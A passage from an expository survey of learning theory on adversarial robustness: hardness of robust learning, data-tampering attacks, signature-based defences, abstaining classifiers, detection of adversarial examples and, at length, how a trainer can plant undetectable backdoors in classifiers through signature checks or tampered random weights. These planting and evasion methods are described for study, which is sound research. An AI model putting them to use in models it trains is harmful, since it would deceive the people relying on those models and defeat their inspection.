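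For inputs of ℓ2 length at most 1, M is of order 1/γ², so the running time is about 2^(1/γ²) times a polynomial. For ℓ∞ changes, M is larger by a factor of log d, and the running time is about d^(1/γ²). With γ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants in the exponent, 2^(1/γ²) is about 10³⁰ and d^(1/γ²) is 10³⁰⁰.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no proper learner that must withstand nearly the attacker's full range of ℓ∞ changes can do substantially better than this algorithm, even if it is allowed a robust error 50% above the best. The proof assumes, roughly, that even approximately solving the satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already given nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ℓ2, and left open what improper learners could achieve. For proper learners of halfspaces, ℓ∞ changes,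 which researchers use most often for images, are therefore harder to handle than ℓ2 changes.

### Efficient learners for bell-shaped data

Faster algorithms exist if the data are well behaved. The standard improper method for agnostic learning, polynomial regression, fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign. On Gaussian data, it comes within ε of the best halfspace's ordinary error in time about d^(1/ε²). Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, observed that the classifier it produces may not be robust at all, even though halfspaces are.

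For instance, one classifier outputs the sign of the product of 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Changing the sign of any one coordinate flips the output. About 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero, so a change of 0.01 is enough to flip the output on those inputs. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, a change of that size can flip the output on only 0.8% of inputs.

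Lange and Vasilyan repair the method in three steps. First, they add constraints to the regression so that random noise rarely changes the answer. Second, they convert the polynomial's values into yes-or-no answers, using up to four cut-offs in different parts of the space. Third, for each input they estimate how often random nearby points get a different answer, and flip the answer if most of them do. This step is a form of randomized smoothing, which practitioners also use. The resulting classifier has an error within order ε of the best halfspace's, and only a fraction of order r + ε of inputs lie within distance r of a point that gets a different answer.

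The running time is still about d^(1/ε²), so robustness adds almost nothing to it. But for ε = 0.1 this is about d¹⁰⁰, which is polynomial in d but far too slow in practice. The guarantee also requires a distribution with equal spread in all directions, thin tails, and a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is a concave function).

Smoothing doesn't extend far beyond halfspaces. Suppose the true rule answers "yes" only in a band of width r/100 between two parallel boundaries. Almost all random points at distance about r from a point in the band fall outside it, so smoothing erases the band. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) found a method that works for every classifier with a small boundary, though only on Gaussian data. In their definition, a classifier has boundary ratio K if, for every r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within distance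 r of its boundary.

Ideally, the learner would fit a polynomial whose highest and lowest values within distance r of an input are usually close together. But computing those extremes is NP-hard in general, so Lange and colleagues give the polynomial an extra variable, a, for the attacker's range. Its value at (x, a) should be an upper bound on the values within distance a of x, and its value at (x, −a) a lower bound. To enforce this, they require the polynomial to rise at least as fast when a increases as it does when x moves in any direction. This constraint is convex, so an efficient algorithm can handle it. It limits the effect of every attack within range, whereas adversarial training penalises a network only for the attacks tried during training.

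The learned classifier's ordinary error is within ε of that of the best classifier with boundary ratio K, and at most an O(Kr) fraction of inputs lie within r of its boundary. The table gives running times for some familiar classes and lower bounds for algorithms in the statistical query model. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class | Boundary ratio K | Running time | SQ lower bound |
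|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | constant | d^(1/ε⁴) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | d^(log m/ε⁴) | d^(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | d^(m²/ε⁴) | d^(m²/ε²) |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | d^(√d/ε⁴) | 2^(√d + log d/ε²) |

If the attacker's range r is at most of order ε/K, the ε⁴ in the running times improves to ε². The lower bounds apply even to learners that ignore robustness, so on Gaussian data, requiring robustness adds little to either the error or the computing time for these classes. Lange and colleagues extend the result to a wider family of log-concave distributions, assuming a conjectured approximation property holds. Photographs don't fit that family either. Under a log-concave distribution, the average of two inputs is at least as likely as the less likely of the two, but averaging a photograph of a horse with one of a ship doesn't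 produce a plausible photograph.

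## 2017 to 2025: attackers with limited computing power and classifiers that may abstain

The learners described so far must withstand every x′ in B(x), including any that nobody could find. Cryptographers usually require only that no efficient attacker can break a cipher, even if someone with unlimited time could. The same standard for classifiers would allow adversarial examples to exist, as long as they are hard to find. Limited computing power, which was an obstacle for the learner in the tasks of 2018 and 2019, would then be an obstacle for the attacker.

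Garg and colleagues define this weaker kind of robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a fresh example (x, y) and gives it to the attacker, who may run h on other inputs and draw more examples. The attacker wins by returning an x′ that is within the allowed distance of x and that h misclassifies. The computational version of robust error is the highest probability with which any efficient attacker wins, and it can be much lower than the probability that a winning x′ exists.

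### Tampering with training examples

The work that led to this question began with cryptographers asking what a virus could do to the random bits that cryptographic algorithms need if, with some small probability p, it gained control of each one. In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended these attacks, known as p-tampering, from single bits to blocks of any kind, and applied them to learning by treating each training example as a block.

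In a p-tampering attack, the attacker gains control of each training example independently with probability p. The attacker, who knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, can replace a controlled example with any other that the same source could have produced. Unlike Kearns and Li's adversary, this attacker can't attach wrong labels. As Mahloujifar and Mahmoody put it, nobody could prove in court that the data weren't genuine. Kearns and Li also chose a special distribution for their proof, whereas p-tampering attacks work on whatever distribution the learner faces.

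The attacker has a particular test input in mind and wants the trained classifier to get it wrong. Suppose a deterministic learner would do so anyway with probability μ, because of an unlucky sample. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, give an efficient attack that raises this probability to almost

μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)).

To judge a candidate example, the attacker completes the training set at random many times, trains the learner on each completion, and counts how often the learner gets the target wrong. The attacker then favours examples with high counts. If μ and p are both 10%, the error on the target rises only from 10% to about 11%, and the attacker would need to control almost nine in ten examples to raise it to 50%.

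An attacker who only wants to raise the overall error does even worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the class fits the data perfectly, PAC learning remains possible for every p below 1. The labels are all correct, so a classifier that fits the whole sample also fits the honest part. If p = 0.9, a learner can collect about ten times as many examples. An attacker who can use wrong labels needs to control only half the examples to make the labels random and therefore useless.

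This protection depends on the attacker's examples being chosen at random. If the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it, up to a fixed limit, PAC learning is no longer always possible, even with correct labels. For example, if two rules differ only on one rare kind of input, the attacker can replace every example of that kind, and the learner can't tell which rule is true.

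### From coin tossing to adversarial examples

Attackers gain a lot of power from choosing where to tamper. Cryptographers knew this from coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send a message and the outcome is computed from all the messages. In 2018 Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed that an attacker who corrupts about √n well-chosen parties can nearly fix the outcome. But their attack takes exponential time, and in general the attacker can't choose which outcome to favor.

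Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, removed both limits by letting the attacker see each message before deciding whether to replace it. They treated the messages as the coordinates of a test input, and the outcome of the coin toss as whether the classifier is wrong. Their attack requires a product distribution, in which the coordinates are independent. They measured the attacker's changes by the number of coordinates altered, regardless of the size of each change, and measured error against the true label of the altered input.

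Adversarial examples exist in this setting because of concentration of measure. If you toss 10,000 fair coins, there is only about a 2% chance of getting 5,100 heads or more, but about a 98% chance of getting a result that can reach 5,100 heads by turning over at most 200 coins. In general, if a set of inputs isn't too rare, almost any input can be moved into it by changing on the order of √n of the input's n coordinates. The set of inputs on which a classifier errs can be such a set. With coins it's obvious which ones to turn over, but for an arbitrary classifier the existence theorem doesn't show which coordinates to change.

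The 2018 attack finds the changes by reading the input one coordinate at a time. It keeps a score, which is the probability that the classifier would be wrong if all the remaining coordinates were random. The attacker estimates it by trying many random completions. At each coordinate there are three possibilities, which depend on a threshold τ of order 1/√n:

- If some value of the coordinate would raise the score by at least τ, the attacker uses that value.
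- If no value would do so but the actual value lowers the score by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best value available.
- Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

Each replacement raises the score by about τ compared with leaving that coordinate alone. The score can't rise above 1, so the attacker makes only about 1/τ replacements on average, which is of order √n. At the coordinates the attacker leaves alone, the score moves by less than τ and doesn't fall on average. Many such small steps are unlikely to add up to a large drop, so the score probably never reaches zero. Once the attacker has read the whole input, nothing random remains, so the score must be 0 or 1. It is therefore probably 1, which means the classifier is wrong.

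For a classifier with ordinary error μ, the attack reaches an error of ρ with an average of at most

(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. With a million coordinates and an ordinary error of 10%, changing about 46,000 of them, or 4.6%, raises the error to 99%. For such distributions and this way of measuring distance, then, computational hardness gives the defender almost nothing. An efficient attacker needs about as few changes as an unlimited one, as long as the classifier makes a reasonable number of errors to begin with.

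The 2018 bound did not cover very accurate classifiers, because its factor of 2/μ makes it useless when μ is below about 1/√n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) covered them with an attack that needs only order √(n ln(1/(μδ))) changes, where δ is the probability that the attack fails. For an input with a million coordinates and a classifier that errs on one input in a million, the 2018 bound allows billions of changes, while the new bound allows about 4,300 for δ = 0.01, ignoring a constant factor. Up to that factor, the new bound matches what an attacker with unlimited computing power can guarantee.

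Etesami and colleagues also found that an efficient attack of this general kind has to test inputs far from the original input x, even though it is looking for one nearby. The random completions do this because they replace everything the attacker hasn't yet read. An attacker who only samples points close to x may need exponential time.

The theorem is much less informative about photographs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so photographs don't come from a product distribution. CIFAR-10 pictures are also too small for the 2018 formula to be useful. Each consists of 3,072 numbers, and the formula allows about 2,550 of them to change. That is five sixths of the picture, which is enough to turn it into a different one.

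The same theorem applies to training data if each coordinate is a whole training example. Suppose a learner trains on a million examples and gets a chosen target wrong 10% of the time. An attacker can raise this to 99% by replacing 46,000 of the examples with other correctly labelled ones. A p-tampering attacker who controlled a random 4.6% of the examples could only raise it to 10.4%. Choosing the 46,000 replacements would take a very large amount of computation in practice, because the attacker has to retrain the model on many random completions at each of the million steps.

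### A task where hardness protects the classifier

Independent coordinates leave a defender nothing to check, because no part of the input vouches for any other part. Garg and colleagues built a task in which one part does. They start from any task with a classifier h that is fairly accurate but easy to fool, and add a digital signature to each input. To make an example, the source draws (x, y) from the original task, generates a fresh pair of keys, signs x with the secret key and discards that key. The new input has three parts:

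x, a signature of x, and an encoding of the public key.

The label is still y. The new classifier decodes the public key and uses it to check the signature. It answers h(x) if the signature is valid and abstains otherwise.

An attacker who wants a wrong answer has to change x, because h(x) depends only on x. The old signature isn't valid for the new x, so the attacker would have to forge a signature for a message that nobody has signed, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. The classifier contains no secret, so reading its code doesn't help.

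The attacker could try to replace the public key with one whose secret key it knows, and then sign anything it likes. The error-correcting code prevents this. If the encoded key has 80,000 bits and the decoder corrects errors in up to an eighth of them, an attacker who can flip at most 10,000 bits can't make the classifier decode a different key. The source could also avoid this problem by using one key pair for all examples, but then the learner would need the public key as extra information, and nobody without the secret key could generate examples.

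An attacker with unlimited time can search for a valid signature. If flipping 20 bits of x is enough to fool h, and the signature has 500 bits, then this attacker can fool the new classifier with at most 520 flips, while an efficient attacker fails even with 10,000. The construction needs signatures much shorter than the key, which Garg and colleagues obtain by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

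The weakness is that an attacker can make the classifier refuse to answer by flipping a few bits of the signature, which doesn't count as a win for the attacker in the game. Refusing may be acceptable for a spam filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person. Garg and colleagues give traffic signs as a case where it isn't, because a car has to make a decision.

They therefore built another task, in which the classifier always answers. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded public key and n copies of a signature. The label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is a random string that isn't valid. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, because it would have to damage all n copies, which exceeds its budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging only one copy, which an attacker with unlimited computing power can always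 do and an efficient attacker almost never can. The unlimited attacker can therefore make the classifier answer 1 on every input, which is no better than a coin toss.

Some other classifier for the same task might be robust even against unlimited attackers, in which case the signatures would be unnecessary. Garg and colleagues deal with this by starting from one of the tasks on which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. After they add signatures, an unlimited attacker can still fool whatever an efficient learner produces, but there is a classifier that no efficient attacker can fool. (In 2022 other researchers used signatures for the opposite purpose, to plant backdoors.)

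### What such a task implies

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose efficient attackers win the game with probability at most 10%, while unlimited attackers win with probability 60%. For a trained classifier h and a randomly drawn example (x, y), a standard translation turns the statement "some x′ within the allowed distance of x has h(x′) ≠ y" into a Boolean formula. The formula is satisfiable exactly when such an x′ exists, and any solution gives the x′. About 60% of formulas made this way have solutions, but an efficient algorithm can find one for at most 10% of all the formulas.

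The proof widens the gap by generating a thousand formulas and asking for solutions to 350 of them. That many solutions almost certainly exist, yet no efficient algorithm can find them reliably. Repeating the construction makes an algorithm's chance of success negligible. This gives an efficient way to generate problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) that nearly always have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. The existence of such problems, called average-case hardness in NP, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which only requires some instances to be hard. The proof assumes that the examples can be generated efficiently.

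The converse is weaker than the win-win theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, which turned hard-to-learn tasks into one-way functions. With a one-way function, whoever makes the puzzle also knows a solution, but here the person who trains h and draws x does not know where the adversarial example is. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational robustness also yields one-way functions.

They also left open whether natural data could support this kind of protection. Photographs don't come with signatures, and if cameras added them, the classifier would reject any picture that somebody had cropped or compressed. It would also be checking where a picture came from rather than what it shows. For ordinary networks, a few gradient steps usually find an adversarial example, which suggests that the search problem is not hard.

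Many adversarially trained networks resist the known attacks on far more inputs than anyone can certify. Some of the uncertified inputs may have no adversarial examples, and others may have some that are hard to find. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that cover only efficient attackers, since these might prove more than existing certificates do. Their task shows that such a certificate is possible in principle, but it relies on deliberately added structure.

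### Refusing to answer on arbitrary inputs

Letting a classifier abstain can also help against an attacker with unlimited computing power, even one who isn't restricted to small changes. People who post forbidden images often evade filters by making large changes, such as covering part of the picture with a coloured rectangle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows any test input.

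A classifier that must label every input can't cope with this, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly. Refusing doubtful inputs isn't enough if the learner must decide in advance which ones to refuse. So Goldwasser and colleagues also let the learner see the unlabeled test inputs before it decides.

Learning an interval on a line shows how this helps. If some training points lie inside the interval, the training set determines its position except for two gaps, one at each end, and the learner avoids all errors by refusing inputs in those gaps. If every training point lies outside, the interval is in one of the gaps between neighbouring training points, but the training set doesn't determine which. The learner can then refuse all inputs in any gap that contains more than k test inputs and answer "no" everywhere else, so it makes at most k errors, wherever the interval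 is.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such c. At that point, h can be wrong on only a few of the remaining test inputs. If it were wrong on many, the true rule would itself be such a c, because it agrees with h on nearly all the training data.

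Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q any other distribution, from which the test inputs come. For a class of finite VC dimension, the guarantee is that with high probability

(share of inputs from P refused) + (share of inputs from Q misclassified) ≤ ε.

A similar guarantee holds when an attacker picks the test inputs one by one after seeing h. The algorithm is efficient if, for any labelled set, the learner can efficiently find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors.

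This generality weakens the guarantee. With n training examples and n test inputs, ε is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, whereas ordinary learning achieves d/n. For intervals, where d = 2, an error of 1% takes about 20,000 examples instead of 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the square root. If the best classifier in the class has an error of η instead of zero, the combined rate of errors and refusals can't be brought below order √η, so it may be around 10% when η is 1%.

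The share of test inputs the learner refuses is also bounded only by ε plus the statistical distance between P and Q, so the learner may refuse everything if the two don't overlap. It needs its test inputs in batches, which suits a filter that reviews a day's uploads at night but not a self-driving car. Finally, the true rule must stay the same between training and testing.

### Detecting small changes

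Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, ignoring computing time, detectors can withstand changes at most twice as large as classifiers can. Many researchers had assumed that when attackers are restricted to small changes, detecting an altered input is much easier than classifying it correctly, even after Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017.

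A detector is robust on x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, the classifier runs the detector and outputs its label if it gives one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector labels, and outputs that label.

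Suppose an attacker made x̂ by moving x a distance of at most ε/2. The search will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so the detector's label for it must be right.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Repeating a bit three times lets the recipient detect two flips but correct only one.

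Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector refuses any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. It also refuses some unaltered inputs, so its ordinary accuracy may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Searching all nearby inputs is infeasible for a neural network, so nobody can use the reduction to build a practical classifier. But the reduction needs no extra training data, so lower bounds on data, such as the one Schmidt and colleagues proved for the Gaussian model, also apply to detectors at twice the distance. Hardness results about computing time don't carry over, because the classifier that the reduction produces is inefficient and wouldn't contradict them. The reduction also doesn't apply to the signature task of Garg and colleagues, where the detector only has to catch efficient attackers.

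Tramèr used the reduction to check published claims. If a detector for CIFAR-10 has 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255, there must be a classifier, possibly a very slow one, with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best known classifier trained without outside data had about 79%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied a classifier far better than the best one known, and none of the papers mentioned such an advance. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors. Results for defences with proofs agreed with the theory. One certified detector had a provable error within 3 percentage points of the error obtained by applying the reduction to the best certified classifier.

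A claim with an implausible implication can still be true, since a slow classifier might be that good. Tramèr replied that nobody knew how to gain robustness from extra computing, and that data seemed to be the bottleneck. Later gains from generated pictures weaken this reply somewhat, because they came from using more computation on the same 50,000 photographs. The broken detectors are better evidence that the claims were wrong.

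### Detection and mitigation

In 2025 Gluch and Goldwasser returned to the comparison, this time limiting the resources of both attacker and defender. They distinguished detecting an attack from mitigating it, which means giving a correct output despite the attack. For classification, they proved that a defender can detect attacks if and only if it can mitigate them. A defender that can mitigate attacks can detect them by running the original classifier and the mitigated one on the same input and raising an alarm if their labels differ. Since only one label is correct, a wrong answer from the original always triggers the alarm. Conversely, a detector is enough to prevent wrong answers if the defender may refuse to classify the inputs it flags.

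The alarm doesn't work for generative tasks, such as writing a summary, because correct outputs for the same input will usually differ, so a difference is no evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed generative tasks for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. A defender may therefore be able to make an attack harmless without learning whether one took place. Research on removing planted backdoors has the same aim.

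## 2022: undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used digital signatures to attack a classifier, whereas Garg and colleagues had used them to protect one. Of this group, only Goldwasser also worked on *Beyond Perturbations*. The attacker is whoever trains the classifier. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The classifier does well on the applications that the bank kept aside for testing. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Measuring accuracy on the test applications won't reveal the backdoor, because such changes almost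 never occur by chance.

Researchers had been planting backdoors in neural networks for years, often by corrupting the training data, while others developed ways to detect them. "Undetectable" usually meant that a backdoor had evaded existing detectors. The four authors therefore began with definitions. One of them, Vaikuntanathan, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the field's reliance on methods without proofs reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s.

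### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be an honest training algorithm, which takes labelled examples and outputs a classifier h. A backdoor for Train consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor also learns from labelled examples, but it outputs a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and outputs an input x′ within a fixed distance of x such that h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x).

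If h̃ classified x correctly, then x′ is an adversarial example. The key holder can produce one from any input, whereas ordinary attackers have to search for one and may not succeed.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Train and Backdoor produce are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. For black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and see the classifier's outputs. For white-box undetectability, the test has the full description of the classifier, including every weight of a neural network.

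Quanta Magazine links the two versions to two reasons for outsourcing. A company without experts accepts whatever model it is given and just tries it out. A company that lacks only computing power can specify the network and the training algorithm and then inspect the weights.

Undetectability is always relative to a particular training algorithm, Train. The backdoored classifier h̃ must be about as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would distinguish them. The same backdoor can be undetectable for one training algorithm and obvious for another, if the second never produces classifiers that look like h̃.

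Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing it in use doesn't help anyone else to use it. The definition compares two efficient attackers, neither of whom has the key. Alice has only the classifier, while Bob can also have the key holder alter inputs of his choice. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the classifier labels differently, and Bob may not reuse an altered input that he received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every strategy Bob might follow, Alice has one that succeeds almost as often. The comparison is necessary because the classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can find without the key.

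### Backdoors from digital signatures

A simple backdoor needs no cryptography. The trainer divides the bits of the input into 100 groups and randomly chooses whether each group's sum should be even or odd. If all 100 sums match this secret pattern, the backdoored classifier outputs the label given by one reserved bit of the input. Otherwise it outputs the same label as h. The key holder can get either label for any input by setting the reserved bit and then flipping at most one other bit in each group. Someone who tries a million inputs without knowing the pattern has a chance below 10⁻²⁴ of finding one that passes.

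Black-box undetectability is therefore easy to achieve, even without unproven assumptions. But the classifier's code contains the pattern, so anyone who reads the code can use the backdoor. Anyone who collects enough altered inputs can also work out the pattern.

Digital signatures fix this. The trainer generates a pair of keys, puts the public key into the classifier and keeps the secret one. The classifier reads every input as three parts, (w, y, σ). Most of the input belongs to w, while y is a single bit and σ is a string of n bits. Then

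h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To alter an input, the key holder sets y to get the desired answer, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. In a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, the key holder could store y and a 500-bit signature in the least significant bits of 501 of the 3,072 brightness values. Each value would change by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks on these pictures.

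Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, this construction gives every training algorithm a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the classifiers h and h̃ give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A black-box test that distinguishes them must therefore submit such an input. A forger who knows h and the public key could run the test, answer its queries, and search them for a valid signature. This would be an efficient way to forge signatures without the secret key, which the signature scheme makes infeasible.

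Reading the code doesn't help to find such an input either, because the code contains only the public key. An expert at the bank may know exactly how the backdoor works and still be unable to produce an application that triggers it. For everyone except the key holder, h̃ is as robust as h. This resembles the computational robustness of Garg and colleagues, but they needed data that came with signatures. Here the trainer puts the signature check into the classifier, so the construction works for any data with enough bits to hold a signature.

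The backdoor is non-replicable because each altered input that Bob buys carries a signature valid only for that input. The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable, which means that even someone who has seen signatures for many messages of their choice can't produce a new valid one. In the proof, Alice generates her own pair of keys, replaces the public key in h̃ with hers, and runs Bob's strategy on the result, acting as the key holder and signing whatever he asks. The adversarial example that Bob's strategy produces can't contain a new valid signature, so it must exploit an ordinary weakness of h. It therefore works just as well against the original h̃, and Alice has found it without buying anything.

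Anyone who reads the classifier's description can see a signature check that Train would never have put there, so the construction is not white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the check less conspicuous. Four layers of a neural network can carry out the check for one lattice-based signature scheme, provided that some units compute sines. They say that such networks resemble naturally trained ones, but they couldn't prove that no efficient test could distinguish the two.

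Obfuscation, which turns a program into an unreadable one with the same behaviour, doesn't solve the problem either. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides only the differences between programs that behave identically, and h̃ and h behave differently on signed inputs. Obfuscated code would also stand out, because an honest training algorithm doesn't produce it. Zamir, another co-author, told Quanta Magazine that it might still look suspicious but would give the trainer plausible deniability.

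### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

To get white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to training algorithms that make many random choices, since a trainer can hide something in those. One is the method of random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. It trains a network with a single hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the algorithm draws a list g of d random numbers from a standard bell curve, and a random number b between 0 and 1. It never changes them afterwards. On an input x, the unit computes the feature

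cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x means g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum. Training only has to choose these final weights, and any method for training linear classifiers will do.

The dishonest trainer first picks a secret key s, which is a list of d numbers. The trainer then draws each g so that g·s is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as −1.5 or 3.5. Everything else is the same as in the honest algorithm.

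To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input. Since g·(x + s) = g·x + g·s, and g·s is about k + ½ for some whole number k, each feature becomes

cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(k + ½)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b)).

The minus sign appears because the shift is an odd number of half-turns. The value of k can differ from unit to unit, but every feature changes sign, as in this example with two units:

| Unit | g·x + b | Feature | g·s | Feature after adding s |
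|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |

If the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 0.24 before the change and −0.24 after it. The same happens for any other weights, so the trainer doesn't need to know in advance what the training data or the last layer's weights will be.

Because g·s is very close to, but not exactly, a half-integer, the features flip only approximately. The theorem therefore assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero on valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that standard attacks can handle inputs where the sum is that close to zero.

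### Why the weights look random

Each g is a point in d-dimensional space. The honest algorithm's points form a round cloud, denser in the middle. The dishonest trainer's points form a similar cloud, but in thin, equally spaced layers at right angles to s. The layers are visible only to someone who looks along s. Cryptographers call this layered distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

Bubeck and colleagues had used a similar pattern in their hidden-subspace task, and left open whether the task is hard for algorithms outside the statistical query model. In *Continuous LWE* (2020), Bruna, Regev and colleagues answered this question for a variant with equally spaced layers, by introducing CLWE and connecting it to lattice problems.

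A CLWE sample consists of a point y from a round cloud and a number z between 0 and 1, where

z = γ(y·u) + a small random error, keeping only the fractional part.

Here u is a secret vector of length 1, and γ determines how quickly z cycles from 0 to 1 as y moves along u. The problem is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

The reduction from CLWE to pancakes keeps only the samples in which z is close to ½ and then discards z. If z was random, the remaining points still form a round cloud. If z came from the formula, γ(y·u) is close to a whole number plus one half for every remaining point, so the points form pancakes with s = γu. A test that tells pancakes from a round cloud therefore solves CLWE.

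Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector. It would work on every lattice, including the hardest ones. The theorem requires that γ be at least 2√d and that the error not be too small. Some error is necessary because without it an efficient algorithm can find u, just as Gaussian elimination solves LWE when its equations have no errors.

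Their proof would give no evidence that CLWE is hard if lattice problems were easy for quantum computers but hard for ordinary ones. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) avoids this problem with a direct reduction that involves no quantum computing, so an efficient algorithm for CLWE on an ordinary computer would also solve LWE on an ordinary computer.

The last step is to show that a test for backdoored networks would recognise pancakes. Suppose an efficient white-box test exists, and you are given m points that form either a round cloud or pancakes. You can use the points as the lists g of a network's m hidden units, draw each b at random, and train the final weights honestly. The resulting network is distributed exactly like the output of Train if the points came from a round cloud, and like the output of Backdoor if they came from pancakes. You can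 therefore find out which kind of points you received by running the test on the network. Combined with the earlier reductions, this means that a detector for this backdoor would solve lattice problems that cryptographers have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

This result rules out detectors that no one had tried by 2022 as well as existing ones. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry had proposed searching inside a network for statistical traces of corrupted training data. No method of this kind can detect the pancakes unless it also solves the lattice problem, even if it is given the training data and all the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used.

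The trainer tampers only with the source of random numbers. Even if the bank chose the algorithm, supplied the data, and demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran this algorithm on these data, the company could still plant the backdoor, as long as it picked the random numbers itself. Cryptographers already knew of this kind of attack. In 2007 Shumow and Ferguson showed that a random number generator in an American government standard could contain a secret that lets its designer predict the output.

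### The size of the change, and the exposed key

In the form described so far, the key is too large for a subtle attack. Its length γ is at least 2√d, whereas an input with entries of size about 1 has a length of only √d. The trainer can't simply shorten the key, because neighbouring layers are 1/γ apart, so a shorter key spaces them more widely and makes them easier to find. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves CLWE in about e^(γ²) time, which is feasible when γ is small.

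Goldwasser and colleagues instead confine the pancakes to a small part of the input. With a million coordinates, for example, the trainer can pick 100 at random and use 100-dimensional pancakes there, with ordinary random numbers everywhere else. The key has only 100 nonzero entries, and its length is 2√100 = 20, compared with a length of about 1,000 for a typical input. In general, for any whole number c, a backdoor can change d^(1/c) of the d coordinates and move the input by 2d^(1/(2c)). Gupte and colleagues also cover secret directions with few nonzero entries.

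But detecting the backdoor now only requires solving a problem in 100 dimensions, and cryptographers normally rely on several hundred. The theorem guarantees undetectability as d grows, and for an input of fixed size, making the change smaller makes the backdoor easier to detect. Each of the 100 altered coordinates also moves by about 2. A pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can't change that much, so for pictures the training algorithm would have to stretch the scale first.

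The other weakness of this backdoor is that Activate adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, and can then flip the classification of any input. A customer of the loan company who compares the two versions of his application could sell the same change to other applicants. In 2022 it was an open question whether a natural training algorithm can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The key may also give its owner little advantage, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key holder.

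### A version with ReLU units

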